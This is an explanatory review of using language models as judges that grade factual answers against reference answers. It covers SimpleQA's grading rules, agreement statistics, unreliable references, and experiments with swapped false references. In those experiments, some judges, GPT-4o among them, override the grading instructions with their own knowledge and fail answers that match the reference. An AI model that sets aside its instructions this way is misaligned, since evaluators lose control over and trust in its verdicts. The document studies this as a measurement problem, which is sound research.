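# Can a language model with reference answers reliably grade factual accuracy in law, history, biology and other fields?

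## How a model grades answers against a reference, and how the grader is checked

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions fluently even when they are wrong. To measure how often they are right, developers and researchers ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions and compare each answer with a reference answer that people settled on beforehand. People, or a simple program that looked for identical text, used to make the comparison. Today a second language model often does it, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge".

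A model that grades answers is called the judge. It grades a candidate answer, usually written by another model, and receives a reference answer as the correct one. Such tests have now produced scores for law, history, biology and many other fields. Whether a score of 80% in law deserves as much trust as a score of 80% in biology depends on how the judge uses the reference answer and how researchers checked its grading.

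### From question to verdict

Badshah and Sajjad (2024) describe the procedure with two formulas in *Reference-Guided Verdict*. The evaluators put the question x, the candidate answer a and the reference answer r into one prompt, P = {x, a, r}. The judge J reads the prompt and returns a verdict, V = J(P). The prompt also tells the judge which verdicts it can give and when to give each. In the simplest version, the judge answers true or false. Other versions add a third label for noncommittal answers or ask for a score on a scale. For long answers, a list of criteria (a rubric) may replace the single reference answer. The evaluators then report the share of answers marked correct.

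For a concrete case, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual answers, ask on what day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The reference answer is June 24, 1896. Suppose three models reply as follows:

- "Racim was born on the 24th of June, 1896."
- "1896."
- "June 24, 1898."

The first reply is a paraphrase that any competent judge should pass, and the last is wrong. The middle one, "1896", is true but leaves out the day and the month, so two judges can mark it differently and both be following their instructions correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) counts "December" as incorrect where the reference answer is "December 20", so "1896" would fail by that rule. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge to accept "a different but correct level of specificity",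 so "1896" could well pass. It would almost certainly pass under the prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which asks the judge to mark an answer correct if any part of it agrees with the reference.

### Why string matching lost its place, and where it survives

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as testing whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. When the set has only one member, a program can compare the text letter by letter. Most questions have too many correct paraphrases to list, so grading them requires a judge. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for example, the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model replies "the FBI" or "F.B.I."

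Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of pub-quiz questions, and compared several ways of grading the answers with the marks of human graders. Agreement between exact matching and the human graders was 26 percentage points lower than agreement among the humans themselves. A looser program, which passes any response containing the reference answer, did better. It would still pass "Racim was not born on June 24, 1896" if the reference answer were "June 24, 1896", and many of its individual marks were wrong, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. That may be enough for choosing the best model, but it isn't enough for measuring a model's score.

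Grading is also easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to compare two answers and doesn't need knowledge of the subject. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems for which a rule-based program supplied the true marks. They measured each judge's agreement with those marks using Scott's pi, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Even a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. But the researchers note that when a question has many different correct answers, comparing an answer with a single reference can be harder than checking it directly. Their example is a request for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Anyone can look for the cycle, but deciding whether two graphs are the same is notoriously hard.

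Some current pipelines still begin with a string match. In the search tasks of Zhang and colleagues, an exact match counts as correct, and only the remaining answers go to the judge, which can accept correct answers in other words. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test on scientific diagrams, likewise applies fixed rules first and uses a judge for the doubtful cases. Matching first saves money and ensures that an answer identical to the reference is not marked wrong. Several judges made that mistake on some answers when Thakur and colleagues gave them the reference answer, word for word, as the candidate answer. Those were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

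### The instructions behind SimpleQA

SimpleQA is probably the best example of how much grading instructions have to specify. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built it at OpenAI and describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. They kept a question only if a second person independently arrived at the same answer.

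The grader gives each answer one of three labels. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. For the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know the answer to that question" is not attempted.

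The full prompt runs to almost a thousand words, most of them examples. "San Francisco" is accepted for "San Francisco, California" when the question asks for a city. Misspelt names are accepted if they clearly refer to the same person. Not every example clearly fits the definitions. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, while "Malia" with a statement of uncertainty about the other child is graded not attempted. Neither answer contradicts the reference, so the different grades seem to depend on the statement of uncertainty, which is not part of the definitions. One of Wei and colleagues' own checks is relevant to Racim's "1896", because the judge marked as incorrect an answer that gave only the year when the question asked for month and year.

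The judge's choice between "incorrect" and "not attempted" affects the overall score. SimpleQA reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, the F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + n). A model with 30 correct answers, 50 incorrect and 20 not attempted scores 33.3%. If the judge grades those 20 as incorrect, the model scores 30%.

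In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and revised the prompt. To find the weak spots, they had the judge grade each answer ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the answers whose grades varied most. These were mostly approximate numbers, soft refusals, claims that the information does not exist, and correct answers that included something extra. Averaging over many runs reduces this random variation but does not remove systematic error.

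Numeric reference answers changed the most. The old rule required a reply to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. The new reference answers give an acceptable range. Small counts must still be exact, but the range is roughly 1% either way for mid-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. For instance, the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is now "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", so a reply of 8,333, which the old judge marked incorrect, is correct. This rewriting alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

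The revised prompt also tells the judge to grade only the part of the reply that answers the question and to ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one is now graded as not attempted instead of incorrect.

Other evaluators write their own versions of the SimpleQA grading prompt, so two scores labelled SimpleQA may follow different rules. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) is a few lines long and has no examples. It tells the grader to mark an answer incorrect if it is incomplete or "adds a false claim". A correct answer with a false aside about something else would therefore fail under this prompt but pass under the rules of Haas and colleagues.

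### Testing the judge against people

Evaluators check how well a judge follows its instructions by having people mark a sample of candidate answers and comparing their marks with the judge's. The sample is often small. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two, though they say this was not a formal study. Ibrahim and colleagues had two members of their team mark 235 answers using the judge's criteria. The two people agreed with each other on 95.7% of the answers, while the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

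Agreement between human graders matters as much as the judge's agreement with them, because it shows how clear the task is. On TriviaQA, three human graders in the study by Thakur and colleagues agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, so nearly every departure from that majority is an error by the judge. Badshah and Sajjad had three graduate students mark answers by the model Llama-3.1 70B. All three gave the same mark on 99% of the TriviaQA answers, but on only 84% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The scores from a majority vote of three judge models were also further from the human scores on TruthfulQA (48% against 55%) than on TriviaQA (85% against 88%). With 100 questions in each set, these gaps are rough, but they point to a problem for any field whose experts disagree about what a good answer is.

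### Measures of agreement and error, on an invented table

Percentages of agreement are easy to misread. Suppose human graders and a judge have each marked the same 100 candidate answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 70 + 18 answers, or 88%. If we assume for now that the people's marks are right, the judge has made 10 strict errors, where it marked a correct answer wrong (some researchers call this overcalling), and 2 lenient errors, where it marked a wrong answer correct. Its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it marks correct, is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

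Some of the 88% would have come about by luck. Two graders who marked at random, but kept to the proportions in the table, would both choose "correct" on 0.80 × 0.72 = 57.6% of the answers and both choose "wrong" on 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6%, which makes 63.2% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got beyond that, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) ≈ 0.67

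A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. (Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more graders.)

The people gave the model 80% and the judge gave it 72%. Strict and lenient errors offset each other in the score, so the gap is the difference between their counts, here 10 − 2 = 8 points. A second judge with 6 errors of each kind would also agree with the people on 88% of answers, but it would give the model exactly 80%. A third judge with 12 strict errors and no lenient ones would also agree on 88%, but it would give the model 68%. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show how far a judge's score is from the people's. Kappa is misleading here, because it is higher for the third judge (0.69), whose score is 12 points off, than for the second (0.63), whose score matches the people's.

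*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, contains a real table similar to the invented one. The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge passed about 62% of all the answers and the people 72%.

When a model judge and a human each mark the same answers right or wrong, their overall scores canndiffer by more than the rate at which they disagree. *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur and colleagues, reports judges that agree with humans more than 90% of the time but whose scores differ from the human ones by more than 10 points. That is impossible for a single set of right-or-wrong marks. Perhaps the figures are averages over several models. The paper also finds that even the best judges were up to 5 points off, which is compatible with this limit.

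A judge also distorts different models' scores by different amounts. If the first judge grades a weak model that gets only 20 answers in 100 right, it will on average pass 17.5 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, for a score of 25.5%. The strong model lost 8 points and the weak one gained 5.5, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 46.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge overstates low accuracy and understates high accuracy. At the extreme, a judge that passes everything gives every model 100%. Evaluators who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the raw score.

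Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers deserve the same mark. In *Diagram-MMU*, human graders checked 130 answers marked by fixed rules and 70 marked by the judge. The rules' marks matched the human marks 99.2% of the time, with a kappa of zero, while the judge's matched 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.839. The zero follows from the formula, which subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement. The two are equal if one side gives every answer the same mark. A kappa reported without the table of marks behind it is therefore about as hard to interpret as a bare percentage.

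Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the pooled proportions of both graders, because kappa does not fully penalize a judge for being more generous or more severe than human graders. In the invented table, the switch lowers the score only from 0.674 to 0.671. Where judges award points on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

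### Three things that "accurate" can mean

All of these measures compare the judge with human graders, who can get the facts wrong or correctly match an answer to a reference that is itself wrong. Calling a judge "accurate" can mean that it agrees with the reference answer, that it agrees with people, or that it tells true answers from false ones.

To check SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of its questions. The grading model marked 56 of the answers incorrect, and the researchers reviewed all 56 by hand. In 15 cases, the model should have marked the answer correct. In 13, the model was right because the person had answered incompletely or misread a source. In the other 28, the benchmark was at fault because the question was ambiguous, reputable sources contradicted each other, or there was more than one correct answer.

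The 15 disagreements with the reference answer make up fewer than 2% of the answers that deserved to pass, but more than a quarter of all the "incorrect" marks, because the person was nearly always right. The same will happen to any judge that grades a very good model, because the model makes few real errors and the judge's own mistakes become a growing share of the errors it reports.

A model judge and a human grader can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong because they rely on the same incomplete reference answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference answer gives only one of those years and a model gives the other, a judge and a human who both follow the reference will mark the model wrong. Human graders in these studies usually work from the same reference answer as the judge.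 Thakur and colleagues told theirs to pass any answer that matched a reference answer in meaning, and Badshah and Sajjad asked theirs to mark answers by how well they aligned with it. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers rated legal answers with the official answer in front of them, which they thought made specialized legal expertise unnecessary.

Only going back to the sources can reveal that kind of error, which is slow. Wei and colleagues did this for the 56 answers that the judge had rejected. Their estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty assumes that the judge passed no wrong answers among the other 944.

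## Three views of what such grading can establish

Suppose a judge agrees with human graders on 95% of the answers in a test. Researchers interpret such results in three ways. Some think a good reference answer removes most of the difficulty of grading, so the judge should do about as well in any subject with good references. Others reply that the judge and the graders have only read the same references in the same way, and that the references may be false. A third group accepts the result for that test and those graders but wants a new check before anyone uses the judge in another field. Few of the researchers below hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best evidence against each view comes from its own supporters.

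### A reference replaces knowledge with comparison

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on finance questions, including one about a two-year lease on some telephones. Abigail pays $3,000 on April 1, 2023, and $9,000 on March 31 in each of the next two years. The model has to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over two years and charges nine months of the $10,500 annual expense to 2023, which comes to $7,875. A judge that has this reference mostly has to look for $7,875 in a candidate answer. Without it, the judge has to know that the standard allows this simple treatment for cheap items such as telephones, and that the expense is not the $3,000 Abigail actually paid that year.

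If the judge needs no knowledge of accounting, it shouldn't need any of law or biology either, so one small, cheap judge could serve every field. Chandak and colleagues make the strongest case for this. Their mathematics test, which showed near-perfect agreement, was an easy one, so they also tested questions with answers in ordinary words. They removed the multiple-choice options from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and had four leading models answer freely. Human graders then marked 800 responses using web searches and calculators, spending more than a minute on each.

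Judges given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even small models came close. Judges without it did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by two strong ones were lenient. The candidate models ranked much the same whether the judge was DeepSeek v3, Llama-4-Scout or the small Qwen3-4B, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that a judge favored its own answers. They think model judges became this reliable only recently, because older models were poor at matching answers to a reference. If so, some of the older criticism of model judges is out of date.

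Badshah and Sajjad similarly found in 2024 that models which had answered a question wrongly still graded other answers to it accurately when given the reference.

### Taking the reference away, or making it wrong

Krumdick and colleagues tested the argument more directly by changing the reference while keeping the candidate answers the same. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each question, and reviewed the answers for accuracy. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose reference answers for these questions came from GPT-4. Fifteen of those 40 references were wrong or badly reasoned. One has a missing minus sign and gives a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected the references before using them.

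Six models each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. For the finance questions, these were the same professionals. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one version of the task, the judge marked a single response. In the other, it saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference, with an answer that it had written itself, or with the human answer. Because the judges had also taken the test, the researchers could separate the questions that a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas between the human graders and GPT-4o, the best of the six models on the finance questions:

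| Reference available to GPT-4o | Picking from a pair, questions it got right | Picking from a pair, questions it got wrong | Marking one response, questions it got right | Marking one response, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o chooses between two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa falls from 0.86 on questions it can answer to 0.16, close to guessing, on those it can't. With a human answer as the reference, its kappa on those same questions is 0.83, so most of the loss must come from the lack of a correct reference, though some of it could reflect the difficulty of the questions.

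Kappa is probably higher in the last column (0.81, against 0.59) because the two groups of questions have different shares of correct responses, not because GPT-4o judges better when it doesn't know the answer. Its F1 scores for the two groups are nearly equal (0.84 and 0.86).

A good reference also mattered more than model size. On single responses over all the questions, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the human reference. GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as the reference.

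Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human answers so that each led to a wrong result, and tested these as references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges pooled together, kappa was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.50 with a reference picked at random from a different question, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once people had confirmed that they were correct. Whether the reference was correct therefore mattered much more than who wrote it. The researchers conclude that a judge must either be able to answer the question itself or have a correct reference, so people have to verify the references.

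The judges still passed some responses that contradicted the wrong references, mostly because they compared the two badly. In a few cases, though, GPT-4o noticed the error in the reference. One doctored reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed this out and passed the correct response, even though the prompt had told it that the reference is always correct.

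These results are good evidence that references help, but weaker evidence that comparing texts is easy. With the human reference, the five judges' kappas on single responses ran from 0.63 to 0.78, well short of the near-perfect agreement in mathematics. The human graders were unanimous on only 54% of the responses. The responses were long worked answers that failed if any step was wrong, so a grader had to compare far more than a date or a name.

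The judges are also old models, and current ones could probably answer many more of these questions unaided, which makes the problem smaller. It won't go away, because the most informative tests for the best models contain questions those models still get wrong.

### Agreement with the reference and agreement with the facts

The same experiment also supports the critics of reference answers. If a wrong reference can lower kappa from 0.69 to 0.21, then the grades depend on the references being accurate, and a judge that follows the references more closely will reproduce more of their errors. Suppose that 5 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong and the judge always grades according to the reference. A model that gets every fact right scores 95%, while a model that makes only the same five errors, perhaps learned from the same websites, scores 100%.

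Comparison with human graders will not reveal this if they follow the references too. The finance professionals knew enough to catch a bad reference, but they were told to note the error and grade as if the reference were correct. At least one error remained after their review. In a question about loan-to-value ratios, the reference divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gets 33.24%, when the result is 33.26%. This error is harmless because the guidelines allowed small rounding differences. The graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues could only compare each response with the reference, because the questions came from so many specialized subjects. The "human level" that the judges reached is therefore the level of people doing the same comparison.

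For these reasons, Feng, Zhang and Chen (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026) label whether an answer is factually correct separately from whether it agrees with a reference. In a review of legal grading, Nagl (*SoK*, 2026) objects that a single reference answer follows only one line of reasoning, though a case may have several defensible solutions.

How much this matters may depend on the number of acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) contains experiments on tasks with one right answer and tasks with many. When the reference gave the one right answer, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because the correct answers under review repeated it. On 310 summaries, which could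 acceptably be written in many ways, giving the judge a reference led it to fault more error-free sentences. That increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133), so the evidence that references harm grading is much weaker than the evidence that they help. Feng and colleagues concede that complete, current references are hard to outperform.

The critics' other argument is about consistency. Evaluators often use a panel of judges to make up for the weaknesses of any one of them, which works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of any two of the nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ is worth about this many independent ones:

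n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

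Judges of quite different kinds can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, over-literal reading, conventions the judges were not told about, and disagreement among the human raters. The last two are problems with the instructions or the labels, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible judgments.

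These judges were applying labels and rubrics. A reference answer would probably remove some of the errors they share, but an incomplete one would introduce a new shared error, because every judge that follows it will mark the same correct answers wrong.

### Each field has to test its own judge

Both sides can agree that matching works best for questions with one right answer and a sound reference. They differ over how many questions meet that description, and the share probably varies a lot between subjects. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their multiple-choice questions because, without the options, many were too vague or had several correct answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science, technology and mathematics. The near-human agreement they report therefore comes from the questions best suited to matching, and it is weakest as evidence about the subjects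 that lost the most questions.

A closely related view is that a judge's accuracy is specific to a field, type of answer and group of experts. Nagl takes this principle from educational testing, where a score is valid for a particular use only if evidence supports each inference from the answer to the decision.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, for example, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash re-mark 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose one for each model and tested it on the rest. The best method's agreement with the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at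 Cambridge and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan. Somebody who had tested the models only at Cambridge would have chosen the wrong one for Manchester Metropolitan and greatly overestimated how well it would agree with the human marks there.

All three models also gave weak work too many points and strong work too few, so combining their marks did not reliably help. Corsi and colleagues conclude that testing models in a single setting makes them look more ready for use than they are. But their study compared universities within a single subject, and the models had no reference answers. A defender of matching could reply that a reference would have supplied the common standard the models lacked.

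Who does the checking also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. Replacing the smallest judge with one 64 times larger raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

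Narayanan does not claim that either group is right. The two groups also worked under different conditions, since the experts saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones. Judging the quality of a summary involves far more taste than checking a date of birth, so this is probably an extreme case. But where specialists disagree about what counts as a good answer, a judge's "agreement with experts" could also depend on which experts the evaluators asked.

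Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked a judge against experts in one field, computer architecture. Their test, *QUARCH*, has 2,671 questions, including 1,124 that call for a free response. They compared the judge's grades with the experts' on ten models' answers to 100 questions. The judge agreed with the experts 85.48% of the time, and human graders agreed with each other 90.75% of the time. Prakash and colleagues call the two rates comparable, which is fair, but the judge's rate of disagreement (14.5%) is more than one and a half times the humans' (9.25%).

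Checks like this take a lot of time from experts, who could spend it grading answers instead. In principle, they must repeat the checks for each new prompt, judge or type of question. If the defenders of matching are right, most of this work is unnecessary wherever the references are sound.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can answer:

- Do judges follow the reference when it conflicts with what they have learned in training? The case for matching assumes that they do. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this by replacing correct references with false ones.
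- How many reference answers are wrong, out of date or incomplete? If the share is small and similar everywhere, the critics' main objection loses most of its practical force. If it is much larger in some fields than in others, it distorts any comparison between them.
- Do judges' errors lean towards strictness or leniency, and does the direction change with the type of answer?
- How much do verdicts change with another run, another prompt or another judge, and does a reference shrink those differences?
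- Do judges agree with lawyers, historians and biologists as well as they agree with people who grade trivia, and how well do those specialists agree with one another? If the figures are much the same in every field, testing each one separately is mostly wasted effort. If they are not, scores from different fields may not be comparable.

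## Whether judges follow the reference or their own knowledge

A judge has the reference answer in its prompt, but it also has parametric knowledge stored during training. Usually the two agree, and the verdict doesn't show which one the judge relied on. They conflict when the reference is false or out of date, or when the judge is mistaken. The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues suggested that judges mostly follow a false reference, although GPT-4o sometimes noticed the error. *Judging Against the Reference* finds that many judges don't follow a false reference when the question is short and the fact is well known.

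### The swapped-reference experiment

The researchers, from Seoul National University and LG AI Research, sampled questions from four public datasets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that may change over time). They then gave each question a false reference answer alongside the original one.

One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap", the researchers replaced him with another person's name from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 supplied a mistake that somebody might really make, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers discarded any false reference that one of their judges believed. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer to fit each reference,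 which gives four pairings:

| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Verdict the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

The last column follows the reference whether or not it is true. The grading prompt was the one from SimpleQA, which also defines a correct answer by the reference. A judge's accuracy with the original reference is its share of right verdicts on the first two pairings, and its accuracy with the swapped reference is its share on the last two. The researchers subtract one from the other:

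gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and knows all the facts would score 100% and then 0%, a gap of 100 points. A judge that marks every answer wrong would score 50% both times.

Thirteen judges took the test: three GPT models from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. The random swaps on SciQ produced some of the largest gaps. The last two columns of this table split the accuracy with false references into its two parts:

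| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | False answers matching the false reference that it passed | True answers contradicting the false reference that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
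| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

(For the larger reasoning model, the two parts average 84.5%, not 85.2%, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

When the reference was false, GPT-4o failed 85.5% of the true answers and 86% of the false answers that matched the reference. It was not simply replacing the reference with its own knowledge, or it would have passed the true answers. In effect, it required an answer to be true and to match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. The small Qwen reasoning model has a similar overall accuracy for the opposite reason. It passed nearly all the answers that matched the reference and about three quarters of the true ones that contradicted it, as if either were good enough. A single accuracy figure or a single gap does not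 show this difference.

Plausible swaps lowered judges' accuracy much less. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and on PopQA most judges lost less than three points. Real mistakes in a benchmark probably resemble plausible swaps like Lehmann more than random ones like Joyce John II, so the random swaps exaggerate how often a judge would reject a reference in practice. They are more useful for showing that a judge can reject one.

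### When a judge's own knowledge wins

The researchers attributed the failures to the judges' own beliefs and tested this in several ways. First, they asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the new reference. The gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open, so the judges could evidently follow the grading instructions when a swapped reference matched their own answer.

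This test is less clear-cut than it looks, because the judges probably had no firm belief on these questions and accepted whichever reference they received. The original reference contradicts the judge on these questions, so if judges simply preferred their own beliefs, they should have done noticeably worse with it than with the swapped one. They did about equally well with both.

Two more results fit that explanation. The researchers made false references with names from the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views and from the 50 with the fewest. One listed Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, and another listed the little-known Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge has enough knowledge of Dwayne Johnson to rule out that role, whereas an obscure name could belong to almost anybody. In FreshQA,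 the gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on values they could hardly have learned in training: the details an AI agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the ID number of a rental car. The researchers gave each judge a reference text stating the expected value, then replaced that value with a wrong one. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the replacement made the four judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. On a third benchmark, where rules generated the wrong values, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most about 20 points. The judges were two specialized scoring models and two open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't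 cover the leading models.

These experiments suggest that judges follow the reference most readily where their own knowledge is weakest, which mostly helps on difficult tests. Krumdick and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, when given a human reference, graded well on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. The risk that a judge will rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference is greatest with familiar, settled facts, so the same judge with the same prompt may follow references more closely in some subjects than in others.

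### What prompting changed

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to follow the reference. The researchers tried this on GPT-4o, with an instruction to grade only by the reference and not to let its own knowledge override it. They also tried adding worked examples with swapped references, asking for written reasoning before the verdict, and taking a majority vote over several such reasoned verdicts. These are the resulting gaps in percentage points, where lower is better:

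| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Explicit instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Written reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning and majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped on every dataset, but it left a gap of 34 points on the hardest test. Written reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on every dataset. For random swaps, it narrowed the gap only on PopQA and widened it on the other three datasets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had appealed to its own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer said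 Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate answer wrong.

The wording of the grading prompt also matters. With a prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points, more than twice the gap with the explicit instruction. Reports that a judge follows its references should therefore include the prompt used.

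### Whether better judges escape the problem

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that the weakness persists as judges become more capable, and this holds for larger models. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 57.2% with false references, while the 72B version scored only 35.1%. A larger model knows more, so it has more knowledge that can conflict with the reference.

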